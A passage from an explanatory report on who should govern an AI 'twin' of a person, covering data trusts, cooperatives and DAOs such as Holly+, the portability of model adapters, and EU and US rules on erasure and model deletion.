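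The team then used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote on short statements. The vote began with 20 statements about possible users and uses. Thirty-seven people cast more than 700 votes and fell into three groups. One group was comfortable with wide reuse, while the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use. Even so, 90% of voters agreed that users who complied with the licence should get the recordings, and about 80% supported non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and passed their work on under the same terms.

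Ninety per cent of 37 is about 33 people, out of hundreds who sang. The poll was useful for finding disagreements, but it provided a weak mandate for binding everyone else.

Lawyers turned the results into two documents:

- **The Performance Rights Agreement** used the singers' rights as performers to set terms between them and the intermediary. It covered who could use the recordings and for what, along with security, credit and payment.
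- **The Data Rights Mandate** let solo singers, whose voices could identify them, authorise the intermediary to use their UK data protection rights for them.

Neither document made the intermediary a trustee. The first is a contract, and the second authorizes the intermediary to act as an agent. The quotation marks around "Trust" in the title of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) are therefore apt. If the intermediary breaks its promises, the singers can sue under the contract or stop it from acting for them. But they would lack the protections of trust law if it sold the recordings or went bankrupt.

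The intermediary was also not very independent. It was run by the gallery, which had commissioned the exhibition that needed the recordings. Ding was both its steward and one of the experiment's leaders. The choir members did get legal advice from two outside firms, according to Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*. Nothing suggests that anyone treated the singers badly, and a gallery with a reputation to protect may be a good custodian. But a trustee who has to choose between an exhibition and a singer's worries about it should not work for the gallery.

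The exhibition closed in February 2025, after a final session at which members of the public could add their voices to the training data. The Serpentine had published a licence for the recordings in January, and its terms largely follow the poll (Serpentine, 2025). Other people may train models on the recordings for their own non-commercial art, research, education or private use, but they may not redistribute the recordings or extract individual soloists from them. Commercial use requires permission from the Serpentine, which can grant or refuse it at its discretion.

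The licence is revocable, and it requires users whose licence ends to delete every copy of the recordings, but it does not require them to delete models they have trained. Published models must carry a Creative Commons licence, which is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. If the singers changed their minds, the intermediary could therefore recall the recordings, but the models trained on them would stay in circulation. In Joan's case, the recall would miss the more dangerous item, since a voice model does more harm when misused than an old recording of a lesson on titration.

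The Serpentine has been careful about releasing the recordings. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *UK Choral AI Dataset* lists a preview version as available and both complete versions as unavailable. The full dataset has 483 recordings and takes up about 240 gigabytes.

### Rules for data intermediaries in the EU

Data intermediaries serve many purposes, such as collective bargaining, pooling data for research and helping people sell their data (Janssen and Singh, 2022). The European Union regulates some of them, whether or not they use a trust. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers companies that connect people who have data with people who want to use it. These companies must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity. They may not use the data for their own purposes, and if they help individuals use their data rights,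 they must act in those individuals' best interests.

An early draft of the Act suggested that people could not delegate their GDPR rights, which worried supporters of data trusts. The final version says only that people cannot waive them. This leaves room for an agent to exercise those rights, though probably not for a trustee to take them over completely.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to repeal the Act and move a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act. Under the proposal, intermediaries could choose whether to register, and those that did could keep the service functionally separate from their other business without creating a new company. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. It would make intermediaries cheaper to run but weaken the separation that was supposed to keep them neutral.

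Whichever version applies, it would probably not cover a trustee for Joan. The 2022 Act deals with services open to an indefinite number of people, but Joan's trustee would serve only her. The Act also excludes businesses that substantially transform data and license the result, and turning letters into an adapter fairly fits that description. A registered intermediary could store her letters and pass them to a developer on agreed terms, but running the twin would go beyond its role.

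### What a trustee would cost

None of the pilots published a price that would help Joan, but a rough estimate is possible. If a professional trustee charged $200 an hour and spent two hours a month reading a sample of conversations and approving changes, the fee would be $4,800 a year, about five times the computing cost at the rate assumed for the wind-down fund. A lawyer would also have to draft the deed.

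LifeCycle needed at least eight firms for its 500 cyclists, including a data host, a data protection manager and a security company, with two public bodies as sponsors. A trustee that looked after many twins could use some of the same services for all of them. But it would have to read each twin's conversations separately, because Joan's conversations would not show whether someone else's twin had started recommending a tutoring service.

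Most of the projects in the 2021 survey relied on grants, public money or private investment, and only a quarter described any earned income. A grant can pay for a pilot, but a trustee who promises to look after someone's twin for twenty years needs funding for that long. If the start-up pays, the trustee depends on the company it is supposed to supervise. A share of the licence fees would tempt it to approve more uses. A fixed fee from the school would be better for Joan, although the school has its own wishes about what the twin should say. An endowment would be best, but covering $4,800 a year would take $120,000, if the fund could safely pay out 4% annually, and few retired teachers would spend that much on a twin.

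The practitioners in the survey appointed expert trustees less often than they performed any other function. The trustee of a twin would need to understand an unusual mix of things: Joan's wishes, data protection law and what might change when the start-up moves to a new base model. Trustees can hire technical advisers, as LifeCycle's did, but they need to know enough to ask the right questions. They also need practical control over what the start-up runs. Joan's trustee could rent the server in its own name, keep the main password and hire the start-up as a contractor whose access it can withdraw.

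Holding the server makes the trustee responsible for more of what goes wrong. LifeCycle's trustee was legally answerable for the cyclists' data, and Joan's would probably be answerable for the pupils' conversations. A pupil who followed dangerous advice from the twin might also sue the trustee. Professional trustees commonly use clauses that limit their liability. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal upheld one that excused a trustee for anything short of actual fraud, including gross negligence. Joan should read her trustee's liability clause before any other. If the trustee is a company set up just for her twin, she should also check its insurance, because the company may have no other money to compensate her.

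### One subject or many

A trustee for one person does a different job from a trustee for a pooled dataset. Delacroix and Lawrence argued mainly that pooling data gives people bargaining power. Joan gains none by being the only member of her own trust, though she already has some because the school wants her in particular. Her trustee would instead serve as an experienced negotiator and watch the twin when she is tired of doing so.

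A trustee's duty of loyalty is simpler with one beneficiary. A trustee with several must treat them fairly even when they want opposite things, just as the choirs' intermediary had to find terms for both singers who welcomed wide reuse and singers who opposed it. Joan's trustee can ask her what she wants. She can also leave the trustee a letter of wishes, an informal note that trustees usually take seriously but do not have to obey. It might say, for instance, that she would rather the twin stayed silent than guessed. But loyalty to Joan does not protect the pupils. If the deed made them beneficiaries too, the trustee would face the same divided loyalty as the host of Ruth Calder's twin.

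A sole beneficiary can also end a trust more easily than the members of a pooled trust can. Under an English rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), an adult who is the only beneficiary, and is entitled to everything, can close the trust and take the property. Members of a pooled trust can normally do this only if they all agree. Courts applied Guernsey's version of the rule even where the settlor may have meant to add more beneficiaries later, according to Mondaq, a legal news site, and Jersey amended its own law to avoid the same result. The English rule suits anyone who wants Joan to stay in charge, because it lets her dismiss a trustee who has become lazy or expensive. But it also lets a persuasive salesman talk her into ending the trust and signing everything over to him. A deed could require her to wait 60 days and take independent advice, which would give her time to reconsider, but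 as sole beneficiary she could probably override that too.

For a twin that answers chemistry questions, a full trust is probably too expensive. Joan could get part of the benefit if the start-up's contract required her solicitor's approval for changes to the twin's instructions. Her solicitor already owes her loyalty, but the twin would still belong to the start-up if it failed. A trust makes more sense when the twin earns substantial income or could do serious damage, as with a well-known actor or a financial adviser like Ruth. Rich people already use trusts for related rights. Robin Williams, for example, arranged one for his likeness before he died.

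## Could a cooperative or a community of members govern the model?

A professional trustee would cost Joan about $4,800 a year, but a few hundred retired teachers could share the cost of looking after their twins. They could form a cooperative, an organisation that its members own and run, usually with one vote each. Every member would be the subject of a twin, so Joan would vote alongside people in her own position. A community can also form around one person's twin, with members who are mostly fans, collectors or users. If 300 pupils governed Joan's twin, they could outvote her on what it says in her name.

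### A cooperative of subjects

Suppose Joan and 199 other teachers set up a cooperative to hold their twins. Each member licenses letters and recordings to the cooperative, which rents the servers, keeps the adapters and signs contracts with schools. The members elect a board to run it. If an engineer and a part-time lawyer cost $150,000 a year, each member's share is $750. With only 20 members it would be $7,500, so a cooperative that starts small has to grow quickly or find outside funding.

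The group's size would also give the teachers the bargaining power that Delacroix and Lawrence wanted from data trusts. A speech company might give up the permanent licence that its standard terms grant it in order to keep 200 customers.

A cooperative has no outside shareholders, but most of its members can have interests that Joan does not share. An AI company might offer free use of its base model in return for all the pupils' conversations. If that saved each member $300 a year, 150 of the 200 might accept, and the company would train on Joan's pupils' conversations even though she had voted no. Members therefore need to agree at the start which decisions they make together, such as choosing a supplier, and which each subject makes alone.

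MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative founded in 2015, splits decisions between individual account holders and its members. People store medical and health-app data in their accounts and decide whether to share it with a particular research project. Those who join as members also get one vote each on how the cooperative is run. It is a non-profit and puts any surplus back into its work. MIDATA is a fairly encouraging comparison, although a model that imitates someone, unlike a medical record, can keep producing new statements as that person after it is shared.

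Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of ride-hailing and delivery drivers, had an app that members used to track their trips and earnings. It sold insights from the combined data to city agencies. A transport planner would pay little for one driver's trips, so the cooperative depended on pooling them. But in a cooperative for AI twins, one famous member could bring in most of the income. If the members split the fees equally, that person would have a good reason to leave. The cooperative could instead pay members according to how much their twins are used, as the societies that collect songwriters' royalties do for songs, but the famous member might then ask for extra votes as well.

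Neither organisation held AI twins. Performers have the clearest commercial reason to pool their voices, but they have mostly bargained over replicas through unions.

### How Holly+ worked

Holly+, the main example of one person's twin governed by a community, imitates Holly Herndon's voice but not her opinions. Herndon, who later recorded the choirs for the Serpentine, released it in July 2021 with her partner Mat Dryhurst and the music-software company Never Before Heard Sounds. Anyone could upload up to five minutes of audio to a website and get it back in her voice, according to The Quietus' *Holly Herndon Launches AI Twin, Holly+*. When Dryhurst, who is British, tested a later version that worked live, Herndon heard herself singing with a British accent and had to leave the room, she recalled in Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*.

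Herndon and Dryhurst gave a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) a role in governing the voice. Members of a DAO vote with tokens held on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Programs called smart contracts can count the votes and pay out money automatically. Herndon planned to give this DAO's tokens, named VOICE, to collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists she had selected, according to *Caring Trouble and Musical AI* (Cotton and Tatar, 2023).

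The DAO did not decide who could use the voice. In Yalcinkaya (2021), *Holly Herndon on vocal deep fakes and launching her digital twin Holly+*, Dryhurst explained that people could do whatever they liked with it, and the DAO would approve official uses. Listeners who heard Holly+ singing something strange could check whether the DAO had approved it or it was "just like a bootleg". Holly+'s auction site set out the procedure for official works:

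1. An artist made something with Holly+ and submitted it. The artist kept the work and could also release it elsewhere.
2. The DAO decided whether to approve it, giving priority to the most creative uses.
3. Each approved work became an NFT, a unique blockchain record that people can buy and sell, and went to auction.
4. The artist got 50% of the profit, the DAO's treasury 40% and Herndon 10%. On a profit of $1,000, that meant $500 for the artist, $400 for the treasury and $100 for Herndon.
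5. At the end of a season, members voted on how to spend the treasury's money on new tools.

If a buyer later resold the NFT, a 10% royalty was split in the same proportions. A $1,000 resale would bring the artist $50, the treasury $40 and Herndon $10.

The first two lots were machine-learning models of Herndon's speaking and singing voices. Owning an NFT does not usually stop other people from copying the file it refers to, so the buyer of a voice model would not necessarily have been the only person with a copy. The DAO's clearest powers were over the treasury and the official label. Cotton and Tatar similarly argue that Herndon and Never Before Heard Sounds had already made the important decisions about how the model worked, and that the stewards judged only the works people wanted to sell.

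Grimes and Sevdaliza also released AI models of their voices, but without a voting body of this kind. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the artist's usual share at about half the royalties. Herndon's 10% was lower, but the treasury was supposed to spend its 40% on making her voice more useful.

### Seventy sales and no published votes

By 13 July 2022, artists had sold 70 works through Holly+, and the DAO had hundreds of members, according to Ars Electronica's *STARTS Prize of the EU Commission for Holly Herndon* (2022). The announcement does not list the works' prices, so it is hard to tell whether 40% of the profit could have paid for much new software.

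It is even harder to tell how much the members governed. Neither Herndon's interviews nor the prize announcement reports how many votes the DAO held, how many members took part or how many works they rejected. Hundreds of members could have judged the works carefully before the seventy sales, or a few enthusiasts could have approved nearly everything.

The website still worked in August 2024, when a writer for Sounding Future uploaded three sound files and got all of them back in Herndon's voice (*Holly+, Holly Herndon's digital AI voice twin*, 2024). The article described the DAO as still certifying commercial works but did not mention a recent vote. In the later Scientific American interview, Herndon dated Holly+ to "around 2021" and did not mention the DAO. There is no good evidence that the DAO is still making decisions, though this does not establish that it has closed.

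### Why Herndon wanted a community

Herndon wanted to share control mainly because she worried that, after her death, her rights might pass to someone who did not know the values and standards of her work. With a DAO, she told Zora Zine in *Holly Herndon for One for All* (2021), "a trusted group of people" could look after the voice.

Her other reasons were more practical. About two years after the launch, she told Orozco, an interviewer, that contracts and revenue splits would have been too expensive to manage by hand. She also argued that the public helps create a performer's persona, so it makes sense to let the public help govern it. This argument is reasonable for a singer whose fans already make remixes, but weaker for Joan, who taught chemistry and never asked for a public persona.

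Cotton and Tatar object that the group was not very open. Herndon chose who could join, they could not find a list of members, and people without money or connections in the art world had little chance of getting a token. But someone choosing caretakers for her voice has good reason to be selective. The objection weakens the claim that Herndon decentralised control more than it weakens her plan for a trusted group.

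The larger difficulty is keeping such a group trustworthy. By the time Herndon spoke to Orozco, she had never met many of the members. VOICE was an ERC-20 token, a standard type that holders can normally sell or leave to their heirs. If VOICE worked in the usual way, her collectors' relatives could inherit votes over her voice, even though her own relatives might not inherit the voice itself. Cotton and Tatar ask how stewards a hundred years from now would know what she would have wanted, since nobody alive would remember her.

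Members may also profit from uses that the subject dislikes. If the DAO approved an advertisement in Herndon's voice that earned $50,000, the maker would get $25,000, the treasury $20,000 and Herndon $5,000, but listeners would associate the product with her. Cotton and Tatar argue that a scheme meant to reward good stewardship could harm her legacy, because controversy sells. They describe the stewards as sharing the profits, but the auction site put the DAO's share into a fund for new tools. Members who could not withdraw that money had less to gain from a tasteless advertisement than shareholders would. Still, members who collected her work might benefit if publicity raised its price.

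### Who turns up to vote

The best figures on how such groups behave come from DAOs that governed money and software instead of twins. DAOstack, a platform for starting a DAO without writing your own code, raised $30 million in 66 seconds in 2018 and had stopped all activity by 2023. In *The rise and fall of DAOstack*, Davó and colleagues (2025) studied all 92 DAOs launched on the platform and interviewed six active users.

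Half of the 92 organisations had three or fewer members. The researchers excluded 66 as probable tests because they had no proposals or fewer than three voters. Counting multiple launches by the same group as one left 23 organisations. Only nine of these (39%) had first and last proposals more than a year apart, and four lasted more than two years.

These figures only measure activity on DAOstack, and at least one group, dOrg, moved to another voting system and carried on. People also set up some DAOs for a single event. But a twin may need someone in charge for decades, and even Joan's would probably need someone for more than two years.

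About 65% of members in the 23 organisations never voted, and on average only 8% of members voted on a proposal. With the same turnout among 300 members governing Joan's twin, 24 people would vote and a majority of 13 could decide. ForkLog (2026) reported a higher average turnout of around 20% for DAOs elsewhere, but also that more DAOs were pausing or freezing.

Most DAOs give members votes in proportion to the tokens they own (Fortune, 2026), so low turnout gives large holders more power. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 tokens and the holders of only 200 vote on whether a twin may advertise a casino. One collector votes yes with 60 tokens. The other voters oppose the advertisement by 90 to 50, but the collector's tokens, 6% of the total, make it pass by 110 to 90. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) warns that large holders, known as "whales", can also gain power by buying tokens on the open market.

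DAOstack tried to prevent this by making voting power non-transferable. Members were supposed to earn it by contributing, though all six interviewees thought that it depended mainly on money. Power was often concentrated anyway:

| Group | Members | Share who ever voted | Fewest members who together held a majority of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dxDAO, which governed a trading system | 489 | 27% | 16 |
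| necDAO, attached to a crypto exchange | 140 | 28% | 5 |
| Genesis Alpha, which helped govern DAOstack itself | 268 | 48% | 62 |
| dOrg, a software developers' cooperative | 31 | 55% | 3 |
| Kyber, a trial by a crypto network | 4,946 | 1% | 711 |

These figures are for each group's main launch on Ethereum, the blockchain DAOstack first used. dOrg is the closest of these groups to a cooperative of subjects, since its members sold their own work. It was among the longest-lasting, but three people could outvote the other 28. Genesis Alpha shared power more evenly and had much higher turnout than dxDAO, but it broke up in early 2020 after members and the DAOstack team disagreed about accountability and money.

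DAOstack also used a method called holographic consensus to cope with low turnout. Normally, a proposal needed votes from members with more than half of the total voting power. But if enough people bet tokens that it would succeed, it could pass with a majority of the votes cast. The bets were meant to come from independent observers who would profit by spotting good proposals. In practice, DAO members placed 83% of them on their own groups' proposals, and nearly a third of proposals received bets from their own authors. The method did help busy groups get through their business. If a twin were governed this way, someone who wanted to sell a work in the subject's voice could bet tokens to speed up its approval.

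### When the founders move on

A DAO's records can survive on a blockchain after its founders leave, but the members still need software to use them. DAOstack's developers stopped supporting its applications in early 2021, and the web interface went offline in November 2022. dxDAO put up its own version, then voted to stop using the platform a few months later.

Holly+ also depended on its founders, Herndon and Dryhurst, to make the rules, pick the members, find the technical partners and attract most of the attention. A community that inherited only the tokens would still need someone to run the voice model, and that person would be the model's custodian however the members voted.

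Botto shows that a large community can keep an AI project going for several years. The artist Mario Klingemann conceived this semi-autonomous AI artist in 2021, and the 5,000 members of a DAO guide it with their feedback. It had earned $6 million by March 2025, The Art Newspaper reported. But Botto doesn't imitate a particular person, so if its members choose a vulgar picture because it will sell, they don't embarrass someone whose work or likeness the model copies.

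### A veto for the subject

Herndon kept a veto over uses of her voice, although she told Orozco that she might never use it. A veto is the simplest protection against a majority with different interests, and it works even if nobody else votes. Herndon's veto applied to official uses, so she could keep an offensive song out of the auction, but the song might still circulate as a bootleg.

Joan would need a stronger veto, because a twin that answers questions is harder to supervise than one that makes songs. Members could not vote on 2,000 replies a month before pupils read them, as they can with 70 finished works. They would have to approve the twin's standing instructions and then check a sample of its answers. Joan should be able to veto any change to those instructions. She should also be able to suspend the twin, because a veto over new uses would not let her stop an existing one that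 had gone wrong.

But Joan should not be able to veto everything. If a member finds that the twin gives dangerous advice about mixing bleach, the custodian has to correct it even if Joan is embarrassed. The veto also doesn't help if she can no longer use it. Herndon wanted the community mainly for the time after her death, when she could no longer overrule its members.

### Equal votes

Giving each member one vote would stop a rich collector from deciding alone, but only if the group can tell its members apart. One person can open 50 blockchain accounts and appear to be 50 people, which is partly why DAOstack weighted its votes. Davó and colleagues suggest using identity checks so DAOs can switch to equal votes for some decisions.

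They also recommend considering quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last. Casting *n* votes takes *n*² credits, so a member with 100 credits can cast 10 votes, only 10 times as many as a member with one credit. Quadratic voting needs identity checks even more than equal voting does, because someone who splits 100 credits among 100 accounts can cast 100 votes.

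Equal votes suit a cooperative of subjects, because every member has their own twin at stake. In a community around one twin, equal votes can weaken the subject's position. Joan's pupils, for example, might outvote her and have her twin do their homework.

A minimum turnout would help prevent a small group from deciding for everyone, but it can leave a community unable to act. In the Kyber trial, only 1% of nearly 5,000 members ever voted, and 27% of proposals passed. For a twin, the required turnout could depend on the decision. A new commercial use would need a high turnout and would be rejected if too few people voted. The custodian could repair a security fault without waiting for a vote.

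### Uses that no vote can authorise

Members should not be able to allow certain uses by vote alone. The agreement that sets up the community could forbid sexual content, political endorsements, requests for money and any attempt to pass the twin off as the living person. It could require both the subject's consent and a members' vote to lift any of these prohibitions later.

A smart contract can enforce only part of such a list. It can withhold payment until Herndon approves a work, but a person has to judge whether a song is satire or whether a joke amounts to a political endorsement. Members who earn money from approving the work should not make that judgment. The agreement could give the decision to an outside arbitrator and let any member, or the subject's family, bring a complaint. It would also have to require whoever runs the servers to follow the arbitrator's rulings.

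Davó and colleagues also recommend flagging a DAO as dormant if it has fewer than three voters or no proposals for 90 days. They were concerned about money stuck in abandoned treasuries. A group could use the same test to pause a twin whose members have lost interest, after warning the subject and the users. Joan's group would need a longer period, because otherwise the twin might be paused every summer while the pupils were on holiday.

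## Can the person leave, and take or destroy the model?

A pause leaves the custodian with everything it had before. If Joan falls out with the start-up, or loses one vote too many in a cooperative, she may want to leave for good. That can involve four different acts:

- Stopping: the twin no longer answers anyone.
- Exporting: Joan gets a copy that she or a new custodian can use.
- Deleting: the old custodian destroys its own copies.
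- Recalling: other people destroy or return the copies that the custodian licensed to them, or that leaked.

Leaving a platform, taking the model, and destroying it are separate acts. Caryn Marjorie left Forever Voices, but its version of her kept running. *Who owns my AI twin?* argues that nobody truly owns a twin that is tied to one platform, as a game character is. But that argument is about exporting the twin, and exporting alone creates a second copy without deleting the first.

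| Part | Stop | Export | Delete | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Yes | Yes | Yes, including backups | Only from known recipients |
| Retrieval store | Yes | The passages, yes; a new system usually has to recalculate the numbers | Yes | Only from known recipients |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes, but it needs the same base model | Yes, if it was trained for Joan alone | Very hard |
| Voice or face model | Yes | Only if the host releases it | Yes | Very hard, and old recordings of its output remain |
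| Instructions | Yes | Yes, as plain text | Yes | No, since anyone who has read them can retype them |
| Conversation logs | Yes | Yes, but they contain pupils' data | Yes, unless a law requires the custodian to keep them | Not from a model trained on them |
| Access keys | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, by cancelling them |
| Base model | Only for this twin | Only if its maker publishes the weights | No | No |

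Joan can reliably take back only the access keys. If a second school questions the twin through the start-up's servers, the start-up can cut that school off in a minute, but if it sends the school the files, Joan has to trust the school to delete them.

Most of the evidence on whether a person can leave comes from comparable cases, such as adapters that tag films and chatbots that remember their users. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a person moved a working model of themselves from one custodian to another.

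### A file of 34 megabytes

The adapter is very easy to carry. Suppose the base model's weights are in grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, and the start-up trains an adapter of rank 16, which means that the thin side of each correction grid is 16 numbers wide. Each corrected grid then adds

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

weights. If the start-up corrects four grids in each of the model's 32 layers, the adapter has 128 times that number, or about 16.8 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 34 megabytes. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, give almost the same size for an adapter on a small Qwen model: 17.4 million weights and 35 megabytes. A file like this downloads in about three seconds on a fast home connection. That is convenient for Joan, but also for an engineer who wants to take a copy on the way out.

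An adapter is a set of changes to a particular base model, like a list of misprints that says what to correct on page 112, line 6 of one edition of a book. If the next edition has different pages, the list is useless. If the publisher has only reworded a few passages, the reader can still follow the list, but some corrections will no longer make sense.

Chen and colleagues tested both situations. Between two generations of the small Qwen model, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24, most of the new layers were of a different type, and the vocabulary grew by 63%, so the old adapter could not be loaded. They also tested an update to a larger Qwen model that changed the weights but kept the structure. The old adapters loaded normally, but their accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The second result is more worrying for a twin, because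 Joan's would still start up and sound fairly normal, and nobody would get an error message. Adapters for image models are also tied to their base models, according to *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), so a face model can have the same problem.

Base models change often. Chen and colleagues counted at least three changes to the model on Apple's devices between mid-2025 and June 2026. Apple used to offer developers a toolkit for training adapters for that model, but Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* warns that the toolkit's last version does not work with version 27 or later of its operating systems. A developer who asked for an update in June was told on Apple's forum that the company no longer supported adapters (*Adapter Training Toolkit*).

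Some hosts do not let customers take the model. OpenAI, for example, lets customers fine-tune its models but does not give them the resulting weights. On 7 May 2026, it told developers that it was restricting this service and that existing fine-tuned models would run only until it retired their base models. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft invited customers to bring their training data and fine-tune the same GPT-4o models on its own service, but new customers had to join by 31 March 2026, and Microsoft plans to retire these models too. A start-up that had kept Joan's training data could have used that offer to keep a model of her running for a year or so longer.

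Joan would be better off if the start-up had used a base model with published weights, because she could keep a copy of the exact version. A small base model, the adapter and her letters would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Rebuilding the twin elsewhere

If the old base model is unavailable, a new custodian could try to convert the adapter to work with a new one. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this without the original training data. It finds the main directions in which each base model's weights vary, matches them, and re-expresses the adapter's corrections in terms of the new model. Conversion takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. On four tests of general knowledge and common sense, converted adapters improved on the base models by 0.848% on average, compared with 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the new model.

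The two figures are close to each other, but both are close to zero. If a properly trained adapter barely changes the scores, a converted one can match it while carrying over very little. The tests also did not measure anyone's style or opinions. Chen and colleagues tried a different conversion method on one of their upgrades, and it performed poorly.

Retraining from the source data works better. Chen and colleagues studied 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. After a change of model generation, a new model without the personal adapter was less accurate at predicting a person's tags than before, by 15.4 points in one case and 12.1 in another. Retraining on each person's original films and tags raised accuracy to 2.4 and 2.3 points above where it had started. So if Joan can take only one thing, it should be the letters and recordings, in the form the start-up used for training,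 rather than the adapter, which is convenient but may stop working next year.

The old twin can also be used to train the new one. Chen and colleagues designed Heirloom for phones that have kept the film descriptions but deleted the owner's tags. The old personal model tags the films again, assigning each tag a probability, and the new adapter is trained to match those probabilities. This kept accuracy at its previous level, within 1.7 points of full retraining. On one phone, the process took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery. Retraining on the original examples still gave better results for writing headlines in the user's style, which is closer to what a twin does.

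Joan could use this method if the start-up let her question the old twin a few hundred times before switching it off. Many companies' terms forbid customers from training a competing model on their models' output, so she would need permission in advance.

A rebuilt twin will differ from the old one even if it is as good on average. Film tags can be checked against correct answers, but there is no such check for how Joan would comfort a pupil who has failed a mock exam. Unless the export includes them, she would also lose any improvements the start-up made after launch, such as a rule about bleach it added to the instructions after a complaint. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one user worried about losing a character built by fine-tuning, because prompts and retrieval had not given it a consistent personality. That is one person's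 experience with an invented character, but it fits the earlier evidence that adapters capture manner better than the other methods.

### Moving a chatbot's memory

The main AI companies have begun to let people move a simpler kind of personal data, the notes that an assistant keeps about its user, though the process is crude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for getting the old chatbot to list everything it has stored about the user. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which picks out what seems important. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. To export, users copy Claude's memories from the settings page or ask Claude to write them out.

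Google accepts memories in the same way. It also accepts whole chat histories from services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which let users download them. Users can import up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Google uses the imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. The feature isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where people have the strongest legal rights to move their data.

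None of these tools transfers a twin. A list saying that Joan prefers short answers and used to teach chemistry would help an assistant serve her, but pupils would not mistake that assistant for her.

The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit founded with Apple, Google and Meta as partners, works on tools for moving personal data. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls progress with AI services "thus far inconsistent and very incomplete". Chat histories are fairly manageable, and the organisation has published a standard format for them. Agents are harder, because personal data may be in their memory, files, permissions or instructions, and there is no agreement on where it belongs. Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, sets out the organisation's five principles:

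1. Users can download their personal data from an AI service, or have it sent directly to another one, in a structured and well-documented format that software can read.
2. This covers personal data, including data used to customise the service. It does not cover "training data, model weights, or other elements" unrelated to the user.
3. The tools follow an open technical standard, and services that accept transfers also allow them out.
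4. AI services communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
5. When data moves directly between two companies, each checks the other's security and privacy practices, and they verify who is asking.

It is unclear whether the second principle covers Joan's adapter. Its wording excludes model weights and other elements "not specifically related to the user", but an adapter trained on her letters consists of weights that relate specifically to her. Riley probably had shared base models in mind, so a custodian and a departing subject could each cite the principle. They could also disagree about who the user is, since Joan supplied the letters, the school opened the account, and the pupils talk to the model.

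The principles are voluntary, and companies that want to keep their customers have a reason to ignore them. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* gives the example of someone who has spent years adjusting an assistant and cannot bear to start again with another one. Leaving a twin's custodian would be even harder, because starting again could mean new recording sessions, and the subject may be too old or ill for them.

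### Erasure and portability in Europe

European law gives Joan better rights to destroy the twin than to take it with her. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example if they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping it. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and records that the law requires. An organisation normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex, which is much too slow if the twin is already giving dangerous advice.

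The right covers the adapter only if the adapter counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considered when AI models do so in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It reasoned that models made to provide information about the people whose data trained them cannot be anonymous. One of its examples is a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic that voice. Joan's voice model plainly counts as personal data. Her text adapter very probably does too, because the start-up trained it on her letters so that it would answer as her.

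Other models need a case-by-case assessment. The EDPB would treat one as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data, by analysing its weights or asking it questions, is insignificant. This matters for the people who wrote to Joan because their words may have left traces in the adapter. Hamburg's regulator had instead concluded in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. But that argument was about general models trained on vast amounts of text and is much less convincing for a file made from one woman's correspondence.

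If the start-up had trained the twin unlawfully, regulators could fine it, temporarily limit the twin's use or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the person. This would make little difference to Joan, because her name on the chat window identifies her.

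The right to take data away, in Article 20, is narrower. It covers only data that people have "provided" to an organisation, and only where the organisation relies on their consent or a contract with them. Guidelines that Europe's regulators adopted in 2017 interpret "provided" fairly generously. They include data a company observes, such as the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but exclude what it infers from that data, such as a health score. Joan could therefore ask for her letters and recordings in a usable format. The adapter probably falls outside Article 20 because the start-up derived it from them, even though it counts as her personal data for erasure. She can ask for access to inferred data under a different article, but that does not entitle her to a working copy of the adapter. Her export must also respect other people's rights, which makes the pupils' questions hard to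 include.

Article 20 also lets people have their data sent directly to a new company where technically feasible. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that this has rarely happened, and argues that technical difficulty is probably no longer a valid excuse. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, also gives customers of cloud services the right to switch provider with no more than two months' notice. From 12 January 2027, the old provider may not charge for the switch. The Act could help the school move the twin, because the school is the customer, but it would not let Joan move the twin against the school's wishes. The old provider could also still withhold its trade secrets.

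### Orders to delete models in the United States

American regulators have made companies destroy whole models. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC had accused it of keeping the photos of people who closed their accounts and of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC obtained similar orders against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition.

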